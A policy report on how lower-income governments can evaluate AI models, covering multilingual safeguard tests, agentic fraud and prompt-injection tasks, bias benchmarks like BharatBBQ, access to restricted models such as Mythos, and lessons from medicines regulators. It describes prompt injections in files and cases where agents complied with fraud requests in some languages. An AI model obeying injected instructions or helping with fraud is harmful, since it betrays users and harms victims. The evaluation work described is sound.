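The multilingual test of February 2025 examined how well safeguards work in conversation. Vij and colleagues report that the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered prompts from three public datasets. The largest supplied 400 prompts, 100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A Japanese dataset added 48 on private and sensitive information. The other 251 were prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions and, for example, reveal a password. A full set had 699 prompts, but the Canadian team translated only 148 into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi.

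A third model judged the answers, and human markers then checked them. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm. Where the judge and the human disagreed, the human's mark counted.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards were strongest for intellectual property and weakest against prompt injection, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

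| Language | Main result | Judge disagreed with humans |
|---|---|---|
| English | Best overall, but weak on privacy | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | About as many unacceptable answers as in English; replies mostly in English or Mandarin | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 21 answers unacceptable where the English one was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | Within about 1 point of English on average, but 8 to 10 points behind on prompt injection | 8.3% |
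| Japanese | Prompt injections worked 64% and 33% of the time on the two models, against 26% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | Gap of up to 31 points between the two models | 5% or less |
| Korean | 98 prompt injections worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Malay | Weaker than English; some answers refused a request and then fulfilled it | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | 65% and 67% of answers to prompt injections acceptable | 10.6% |
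| Telugu | One model replied in English to over 75% of prompts; many answers harmless only because they were off the subject | 15.0% |

A judge can agree with humans on most answers and still pass many unacceptable ones. Japan's team compared the judge's marks with its own on 800 answers. The humans found 111 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 59 of them. For one model, the failure rate was 10 per cent by the judge's marks and 20 per cent by the humans'. The judge's most common mistake was to pass answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

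Translation also caused errors. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Vij and colleagues conclude that prompts need adapting to each culture as well as translating. They caution that the results come from single runs and that most languages had few markers.

A rough first check of safeguards needs little time or equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes one that took about two hours on an ordinary computer. The researchers gave 75 harmful requests to a small open-weight model from Meta in six languages, with software doing the translation and marking. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave eight in Swahili, eight in Bengali and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Yoruba and Tagalog. These results are good evidence of a gap in that model's safeguards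 but weaker evidence of the gap's size, because nobody knows how well the marking software handles Yoruba. A ministry could use such a check to decide which languages to assign its human markers to.

### Agents in nine languages

The fraud and leaks part of the agentic test used two agents, which Seah and colleagues call Model A (a larger closed model) and Model B (a smaller open-weight one). Each was given 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The remaining 25 were harmless requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for example by emailing private data to the wrong person.

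Human markers decided whether an agent passed. Two more models, C and D, judged the same runs so that the Network could measure how often they disagreed with the humans. The table gives the pass rates and disagreement rates as percentages. Some are calculated from the published results for each type of task, and those for Telugu are approximate.

| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed |
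|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 | 16 | 25 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| French | 51 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 | 26 | 48 |
| Japanese | 52 | 25 | not given | not given |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Mandarin | 39 | 27 | 43 | 55 |
| Telugu | 33 | 14 | 35–40 | 35–40 |

These pass rates are far below those in the conversation test, although the models and tasks were different. Model A did best in English and Model B in French. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near one half, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so Model A's six-point gap between English and Kiswahili could easily be chance. The languages were also marked by different people, some of whom were probably stricter than others.

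An agent can pass a safety test because it is incompetent. Canada's markers found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not use the translated tools well enough to finish it. They also suspected that agents resisted malicious instructions in Farsi files mainly because the agents could not follow them. The markers expect safety in Farsi to get worse as models improve. Incompetence may also explain why, in Kiswahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, compared with four of 13 in English. A good safety score in a language that a model handles badly is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than one in English.

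Seah and colleagues found the judges least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but the Australian team's figures show even more disagreement with humans in Mandarin. The results probably differ because the Australian team counted runs that its markers found impossible to assess, while the shared measure left them out. Either way, the judges were much less reliable in these four languages than in English or French.

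The type of task also affects how far to trust an automated judge. In Kiswahili, the judge disagreed with humans on at most 5 per cent of answers in the conversation test, but the two judges in the agentic test disagreed on about 40 per cent. A ministry that has checked its judge on a Kiswahili chatbot would have to check it again before using it on a Kiswahili agent.

*IndicSafe* (2026) shows an affordable way to do this. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge more than 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages and had bilingual people re-mark a 5 per cent sample. Agreement was about 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but it covers all the languages together, so GPT-4o could still be a poor judge in one of them.

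### Mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili

Language matters more for fraud than for software flaws. Kenya wrote some of its tasks for the agentic test around M-Pesa, the mobile-money service of the phone company Safaricom. In one, the agent had to pose as Safaricom's customer service and send a customer a link for changing their PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. In another, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and talk a customer through a payment by dialling a code, which works on phones without internet access. Both agents complied in both languages. They may not have recognised the fraud. If so, local payment habits are as important to test as language.

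Of the 64 fraud tasks in which the user openly asked for harm, Model A refused 56 per cent in English and 39 per cent in Kiswahili. Model B refused 44 per cent in English and 19 per cent in Kiswahili. These gaps are much wider than those in the overall pass rates, and they are the relevant figures for someone worried about fraudsters.

Some invented numbers show how the four parts combine. Suppose criminals ask Model A for help with 1,000 frauds a year, its help is good enough in half the cases where it complies, and each successful fraud costs victims 200,000 shillings. In Kiswahili, *s* is 0.61 and the yearly loss is 61 million shillings. With the English safeguards, *s* would be 0.44 and the loss 44 million. If a rule delaying large transfers to new recipients halved the loss per fraud, the Kiswahili figure would fall to 30.5 million. In this example, Kenya could reduce losses more by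 changing its payment rules than the developer could by making the safeguards in Kiswahili as strong as those in English.

The calculation also assumes that a criminal gives up after one refusal. If criminals could rephrase the request five times, and each try were independent, the model would help in 94 per cent of cases in English and 99 per cent in Kiswahili. Real tries are not independent, but persistence would still narrow the gap between the two languages. A criminal can also ask in whichever language works best and translate the result, so weak safeguards in Telugu are a problem for Kenya too.

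*N* is the hardest number to find. Bengio and colleagues report plenty of evidence of AI-assisted scams but little systematic data on how common they are. Rates probably differ between regions. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias describes AI-assisted fraud by criminal groups as one of the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry more about AI's environmental effects. In Kenya, the best evidence is probably in the complaint records of Safaricom, the banks and the police, so an evaluator needs permission to read those records more than access to a model.

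Filtering requests before they reach the agent might help. Canada's team tried a small open model built to detect harmful prompts, and it flagged 99 per cent of the fraud prompts in Telugu and all of them in Farsi. The team did not report how often the filter flags legitimate requests, which a bank would need to know before using it.

### What it costs to adapt a test

An evaluation of bias needs even more local work, because societies differ in whom they discriminate against. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American test, covers race and religion but not caste. The model reads about two people from different social groups and answers a question such as which of them committed a crime. In half of the situations the text does not say, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps naming the same group is relying on a stereotype. The other half include the missing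 facts, to check whether the model can answer correctly when it has them.

Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted the test to India in these steps:

1. They checked every question template in BBQ by hand. They dropped the race categories entirely, along with 16 other templates that did not fit India, such as one about Jewish greed.
2. They changed 20 templates. An Indian supermarket chain replaced an American one, and a question about terrorism now named Pakistanis instead of Iraqis and Libyans.
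3. They kept 164 templates as they were.
4. They wrote 139 new ones, including 25 on caste and 41 on region. Some of these signal caste through a surname, as Indians often do.
5. They filled the resulting 323 templates with different names and groups to produce 49,108 examples in English.
6. They translated the examples into seven Indian languages and checked the translations, for a total of 392,864.

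Dias adds that before testing any model, the team needed new ways to measure bias and human annotators to check that the templates were relevant. Tomar and colleagues ran the benchmark on five families of open models and found more bias in the Indian languages than in English.

Most of the American templates that the team reviewed for the shared categories (164 of 200) needed no changes. But even a perfect translation of BBQ would have included nothing on caste. Working out what was missing took the most work, and it requires people who know the society well.

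Neither Dias nor Tomar and colleagues estimate what the work would cost in total, though Dias says that adapting or building such tools can take several months or more and that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars. Checking translations is probably the largest cost. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 343,756 translated examples would take one person about 2,900 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Spending ten minutes on each of the 323 templates in each of the seven languages would take about 380 hours, but would miss errors that appear only when software fills in the names.

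Once the benchmark exists, others can reuse it. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open testing framework, has a module called BharatBBQ. The module's categories include tribal community and urban or rural identity, which the version by Tomar and colleagues lacks, so a ministry should read the questions before assuming that benchmarks with the same name test the same things. A Kenyan version would need its own categories, probably including ethnic group and home county.

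### Frontier risks or systems already in use

Some researchers think poorer countries should use their scarce evaluators for something other than frontier models. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (also titled *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*), Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue against safety institutes' focus on frontier risks, and first cite how few algorithms have been audited. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa.

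Their next premise is that these systems can do serious damage unnoticed. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a model that a Latin American country used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model predicted which children the state would separate from their families, because that was easier to predict than abuse or neglect. It had a headline accuracy score of 0.94, but at the threshold used for alerts it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included no children of those ages. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in 2020 and never published it.

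Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that rich countries have other forms of scrutiny besides their safety institutes, while most poorer countries do not. They attribute this more to a lack of money than to a lack of skill, and they want development funders to require independent evaluation of the systems they fund.

Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, so both would gain from such a rule. They also wrongly attribute the *International AI Safety Report* to the Network. Governments at a 2023 summit asked for the report, and an independent team writes it. Still, the report's 2026 edition supports their complaint, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to frontier risks and left out bias, privacy and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

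Segun and colleagues want African researchers to work on severe risks from frontier models as well as immediate harms. They argue that frontier risks are universal even if their effects are unequal, and that African countries may suffer more because they have fewer resources to respond. They add that the science is still taking shape, so rules written without Africans will probably overlook African conditions. Their examples of present harms include AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election and ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for trying to influence Ghana's presidential election. They propose putting the rights of the most vulnerable first, running tests in more than 25 African languages, and creating an African safety institute.

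Galdon Clavell and Magaard's best reply is about what a government's next hire should work on. Britain will test frontier models for dangerous capabilities whether or not Kenya does, but nobody abroad will audit a Kenyan welfare algorithm. If Kenya tries to cover every risk, it may leave the welfare algorithm until last, because foreign partners give more attention to severe risks.

Segun and colleagues can answer that audits of AI systems already in use work for harms that build up slowly and can be corrected, but would not help a country whose payment system had just collapsed under an AI-assisted attack. They could add that the systems in use are increasingly frontier models, as in Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic.

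Galdon Clavell and Magaard are more persuasive about where the first few evaluators should work. All four parts of the risk from a locally built welfare algorithm need a local assessment. For an AI-assisted cyberattack, a small country can use capability results from abroad, but it still has to examine its own exposure. Segun and colleagues are right that somebody has to examine that exposure before an attack, and it may take only one or two people working with the incident response team.

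The two kinds of work also overlap. Eticas assessed a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and found that it had no structured defences against prompt injection. The models in the multilingual test were also weakest against prompt injection. A Kenyan evaluator who learned to test the chatbot for this weakness could use the same skill on a frontier model.

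## How a government gets access to the models

A team in Nairobi can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. To test a closed model, it needs the developer's consent. It can get this by paying as an ordinary customer, applying for research credits or negotiating an agreement. A government may also try to compel the developer by law. Contracts differ, but the usual terms look like this:

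| Route | What evaluators can test | What the provider can withdraw | What the terms usually forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid public access | The released product, with its safeguards on | The account, or an old version of the model | Getting round the safeguards without permission; using the answers to build a rival model |
| Research credits | The same product, until the credits run out | The credits and their renewal | The same, plus work outside the approved project |
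| Voluntary agreement | Sometimes unreleased models, or models with fewer safeguards | Access to the next model, and often to the current one | Revealing confidential details; sharing access |
| Legal powers | Whatever the law covers | The product, by leaving the country's market | Little that a court would enforce against the law |
| Open weights | Everything, including the internal workings | Future releases, but not copies already downloaded | Depends on the licence; some restrict harmful uses |

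Paid access is enough for most of the childbirth evaluation. The ban on getting round safeguards is a bigger problem for fraud testing. An evaluator who asks a model for hundreds of phishing messages looks much like a criminal, and the developer may close the account before the test is finished. The ministry should get the developer's written permission first. It should also ask how long the tested version will stay available, since it cannot repeat the test once that version is withdrawn.

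Even the United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners in government testing, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to submit models for testing 30 days before general release. Compliance was voluntary, and after lobbying the government had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

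Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. But the Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so it probably gives the Commission little power over a model that a company shares only with a few American partners. A similar law in a small country would have the same gap, and a developer would lose less by leaving that country's market.

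### Britain's 17 days

Britain's AI Security Institute has had better access to models than any other body outside the United States. However, it depends on companies' goodwill because it cannot legally compel them to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Giving it that power would require legislation.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official explanation was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). "Because they're American companies," a senior official told Politico, adding that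 the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only some US organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump at the United Nations two days before the story broke.

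On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the White House (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). It is unclear why the administration changed its mind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute probably went without new models for longer, since the request must have come before the first report and Anthropic was already holding back Mythos 5.1.

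The American argument has some merit. A model that can find flaws in government software is more dangerous until the government has fixed them, and every extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But outside testers often get a model only a week or less before release, so a 17-day delay can leave them no time to test it before then.

Britain's case shows that voluntary access depends on the developer's government as well as on the developer. The White House made a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied without a legal order. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models with Britain if they wished, but didn't give Britain any right to them.

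The institute's skill did not prevent the interruption, but it may have helped to end it, because American companies and agencies benefit from British testing. Kenya's team has much less to offer them. If Kenya negotiated early access, it could ask Anthropic to give notice before withdrawing it, but a contract with Anthropic would not bind the White House.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure and support the British firms that do such tests. A poorer government could also start with this work, since many of its questions are about products already on sale.

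### Who got Mythos

The competition for access to Anthropic's Mythos models shows how other governments fare. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Most of those who wanted Mythos planned to use it to protect their computers, not to evaluate the model. A bank that runs Mythos on its payment software learns about the software, and only indirectly about the model. In April, Britain was the only country outside the United States with access, and its institute did evaluate the model. The institute found that Mythos could carry out complex cyberattacks that no earlier model had completed, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*.

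India was the most successful lower-income country at getting access, but it took six months. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that payment companies such as Razorpay and Pine Labs asked for Mythos within days of its announcement. The central bank consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, while the national payments authority sought early access for itself and a few banks. Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which was an obstacle because the central bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store their transaction data only in India.

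On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was giving about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to its Mythos model. Fewer than ten were Indian, according to officials quoted in MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), and they came from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that government agencies had access too. Yet Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that a month later the Indian government was still asking the US for access. Either the June reports overstated what the agencies had, or the agencies lost it when the US government restricted the model later in June.

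In October, CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, was using Mythos to look for software flaws. It worked with limited datasets in an isolated environment and expected to widen the tests if the first ones proved useful, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion. None of them is in Africa or Latin America, none is low-income, and only India is lower-middle-income. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, so one or two African or Latin American countries could be missing from it.

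Anthropic's criteria help explain the pattern. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that new partners must meet its security requirements and estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rwanda has about 14 million people, so an attack on its tax system could not come near that figure, however badly it hurt Rwandans.

Rwanda still benefits when a partner fixes software used worldwide, as long as its own agencies install the fix. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But nobody in the programme is likely to check software that a Kigali contractor wrote for one ministry.

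In South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, the largest retail bank by customer numbers, Capitec, applied for Mythos and was in direct talks with Anthropic by late April. TechCentral reports that most of the big banks were still outside the programme, and that the central bank said only that it was "monitoring developments". In a May speech, *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector* (2026), the central bank's deputy governor, Fundi Tshazibana, said that nobody had independently verified all of Anthropic's claims. Britain had by then published its evaluation, which dealt with cyberattacks. Tshazibana also described a shortage of skilled AI staff among supervisors and in industry, so access alone would not have enabled the central bank to check the claims.

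TechCentral reports that Anthropic agreed that month to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities that includes South Africa. A briefing can help a supervisor decide what to ask its banks, but it doesn't let the supervisor test a model.

Rich countries also had to wait. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in April without agreeing on how to share the model, and Germany's cybersecurity agency got a meeting in San Francisco but no access. The president of Germany's central bank called for all relevant institutions to have access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). In early June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became the first EU body to be offered access by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*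 (2026).

The EU lost its access within days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded model, Fable 5. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council writes that the order came without warning or an end date. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but the company thought they had misunderstood the method's importance. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

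*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to the article. By mid-July, officials were also deciding who could join the two companies' restricted programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), although the White House called participation voluntary. A government that wants access to a restricted model therefore probably has to persuade Washington as well as the developer.

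American public bodies have had easier access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), from 30 November, offers Mythos 5.2 to their security teams through an Amazon cloud service for US government work.

### Do open-weight models solve the problem?

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. The US review planned in August also covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Open weights therefore offer the most secure access, but the question remains how much a government can learn from them.

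Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model trails them by about six. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Raschka's comparison leaves out closed models that the public cannot use, so open-weight models may be further behind the strongest restricted model. The estimates also come from general benchmarks and may not hold for Kiswahili.

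A short test is cheap to run. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, like Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. At one byte each, the parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each provide 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little memory for the computation itself. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, all eight cost $24 an hour, or $960 for 40 hours of testing. Running them all year to serve the public would cost about $210,000. Prices vary and newer models may be larger, but a government will often find it harder to hire an engineer who can set the model up properly than to pay for a test.

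A government can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for it. This saves engineering work, but the evaluators usually cannot inspect the model's internal workings, and the host can close their account.

India's experience gives some idea of what substitutes can do. While waiting for Mythos, CERT-In set up a "war room" to test software with other models. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, put their usefulness at 60 to 70 per cent, but reports differ on what he meant. Prokerala gives the figure as the share of the planned testing that existing models could do, while *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), from the news agency IANS, gives it as the share of Mythos's capabilities that they had. The first version is more useful because an agency can count the systems it has tested. Neither report explains how he reached the figure.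 The testing that existing models can't do could also be what would find the most dangerous flaws, since weaker models may miss these.

For deliberate misuse, testing an open-weight model shows the minimum that attackers can do. If a downloadable model can break into a copy of the tax authority's system, criminals can use it against the real system, and the government needs to act whatever Mythos can do. If the model fails, the government still doesn't know whether a stronger closed model would succeed. In April, for example, no test of an open-weight model could have shown that Mythos would complete attacks that no earlier model could.

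Tests of one model are an even poorer guide to another model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse different things and add their own filters. The two models in the Network's multilingual test differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili. A health ministry that plans to use Claude has to test Claude, because a good result from Kimi would not show how often Claude gives nurses a dangerous answer.

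The ministry could instead use the open-weight model. It would then be testing the system that it runs, and could keep the same version for as long as it liked. But the model would be somewhat weaker, the ministry would have to pay for the chips every year, and for now it would probably have to choose between a Chinese model and one that lags further behind the frontier. Abdillahi warns that Chinese models have content controls that serve state interests. A ministry can test a downloaded model for those controls, but finding a hidden backdoor is much harder.

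### What a government can bargain with

A developer has most reason to give access when it would lose something by refusing. The EU and India both have large markets, and both eventually got Mythos, the EU after about two months and India after six. Many other countries on the June list have smaller markets but close ties to the United States, so market size is at most part of the explanation. The EU's large market also did not protect it from the June order.

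Licensing lets a government set conditions for doing business, as India's central bank did with payment companies. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for breaking the 2018 data rule, and it lifted the ban 11 months later, once it was satisfied that the company complied. Mastercard had a large business in India to protect, but a developer with few paying customers in a country might leave instead. The same data rule made it harder for Indian banks to use Mythos, because the model ran abroad. CERT-In's isolated environment and limited data may show how to avoid this problem, as they let an agency run tests without exposing its most sensitive records.

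Governments can get access through procurement only if the developer wants the contract enough to accept their terms. The US Department of Defense is an enormous customer, but Anthropic refused its demand to use the models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. Anthropic cared a great deal about what the department was demanding, whereas a ministry that wants to test a health chatbot is asking for much less.

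Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic was a chance to ask for access to the models. In Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, critics object that no outside review was required before the parties signed, and that the agreement doesn't say what happens to Rwanda's health priorities if Anthropic's commercial strategy changes. Whitehead describes Kenya's declaration with the company as a framework for cooperation, so Kenya can still ask for more than the declaration provides when it buys a specific service.

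Five terms would help most:

1. Evaluators can test the exact version that the ministry will use.
2. They can try to get round its safeguards without losing their account.
3. The ministry gets several months' notice before that version disappears.
4. It can publish the results, after a short delay if they reveal a dangerous flaw.
5. Its evaluators keep their access even if another part of the government falls out with the company.

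These would place little burden on a developer, and a government has the best chance of getting them before it signs. They wouldn't help against another order like the one in June, so the ministry would also need a plan for running its clinics without the model.

Governments can also negotiate access together. Abdillahi wants African states to do this as a bloc, through the African Union or the continent's free trade area. She thinks this is more urgent than building African models, which could take five to ten years. Requiring companies to host their models in Africa would not guarantee access, because American export controls can apply to a company and its technology wherever the servers are.

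Abdillahi's main precedent is American control of strong encryption in the 1990s, when foreign customers often got weakened products. The EU acted together and won looser rules for its members first, while African states benefited later from a change they had not shaped. She also credits open-source alternatives and commercial demand with ending the controls, so it is hard to say how much the EU's unity helped. Negotiating together did not protect the EU's access to Mythos, which its 27 countries lost as quickly as everyone else did.

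Joint demands are more likely to work on terms that the companies control. If Kenya, Rwanda and their neighbours all put the same five clauses into their contracts, a developer could not easily play one government off against another. Their procurement lawyers could start by writing a shared template, without waiting for a common African position on frontier AI.

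## Technical staff in medicines regulators

A ministry gains little from the right to test a model if it employs nobody who can judge the results. Governments in lower-income countries have dealt with a similar shortage of qualified staff in medicines regulation for decades. Many of their medicines come from foreign companies that know far more about the products than officials do, so regulators have had to train and keep people who can judge the companies' evidence.

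### What an assessor does with a dossier

Oxytocin is a drug that controls bleeding after childbirth. To sell it in Tanzania, a foreign company has to send the medicines regulator a dossier of evidence in a standard format. The dossier covers how the company makes the drug and what studies in animals and people have found.

*Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024) describes what East African regulators do next. Staff check that the dossier is complete, that the company has paid the fee and that its factory meets manufacturing standards. They also decide how thorough the review should be, since a product that a trusted authority has approved may need less work. The dossier then waits in a queue until assessors can review the evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness. Heat damages oxytocin, so they would want to know how long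 the vials lasted in the company's tests, and at what temperature. They send the company their questions in one batch and check the answers. A committee of experts then reviews their report, and in Tanzania the head of the agency makes the final decision.

An assessor's work is mostly critical reading of tests that someone else designed, ran and chose to report. Assessors ask whether the results support the claims on the label, and they do not normally repeat the company's studies. An official reading an AI developer's safety report has much the same job. She would ask which version of the model the developer tested, who marked the answers and what the developer left out.

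The comparison between medicines and AI models has limits because a medicine is a fixed product. A vial of oxytocin made next year should match the one described in the dossier, whereas a developer may replace its AI model within months.

Medicines regulators can also keep a product off the market, so a company that wants to sell oxytocin in even a small country has to hand over the evidence and answer the regulator's questions. Most governments have no such power over AI models.

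Test methods are also more settled for medicines than for AI. PQM's *Protecting Patients from Poor-Quality Medicines in Mozambique* describes how field staff inspect the packaging and use a portable kit to check that a medicine contains the right amount of its active ingredient. Samples that fail go to the national laboratory for the full tests in a pharmacopoeia, an official book of methods and limits. A technician in Maputo who follows the book should get the same result as one in London. AI evaluators have no such book, so they have to assess the method as well as the result, which probably takes more experienced people, but they don't have to inspect factories or pharmacies.

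### How the World Health Organization rates regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, explain how it works. WHO looks at the legal and organisational framework and at eight functions:

- registering medicines
- monitoring side effects
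- watching the market for bad products
- licensing manufacturers and sellers
- inspecting them
- testing samples in a laboratory
- overseeing clinical trials
- releasing batches of products such as vaccines

The full set has 268 sub-indicators, although WHO leaves out functions that a country doesn't need. Each sub-indicator gets one of four scores, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The regulator scores itself, then a team of international experts checks the scores and may watch inspectors at work.

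The result is a maturity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 regulator has some elements of a system, and a level 2 regulator only partly performs the essential functions. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and is the minimum target for most countries. Level 4 adds advanced performance and continuous improvement. The weakest function sets the overall level, so a regulator at level 2 in inspection and level 3 in everything else is rated level 2.

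WHO and the regulator then write a plan to fix the gaps. For example, the WHO Regional Office for Africa asked Botswana's regulator to update its plan and supply more evidence that the plan was being carried out. Suggested next steps included audits with observers and field visits to check how the regulator monitors side effects.

### Ten African regulators at level 3

Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, in December 2018. Ghana followed in 2020, and Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa in 2022 (Vandy, Samai and colleagues, *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, 2026). Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Senegal had joined them by January 2025, and Ethiopia did so later that year. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026 (WebWire, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*). South Africa's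 rating covers only vaccines, as Egypt's did until 2024. No African regulator had reached level 4 by March 2026.

In July 2025, 37 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt, were still at level 1, the lowest, according to the WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025). Between 2018 and 2024, at least 673 regulatory staff from 39 countries had received training or similar support. At least 29 of those 39 countries were therefore still at level 1 in July 2025.

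Regulators usually take many years to reach level 3. Tanzania set up a separate food and drugs agency in 2003 and took 15 more years to get there. Mozambique reached level 3 ten years after a WHO assessment in 2016. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2021) found that in 2019 Mozambique's regulator was still a department of the health ministry, with five reviewers for 208 applications. A new authority then replaced the department and earned an international certificate for quality management, after audits that had begun in 2018. Club of Mozambique reports that the authority's chair thanked WHO and two donor programmes for technical and financial help.

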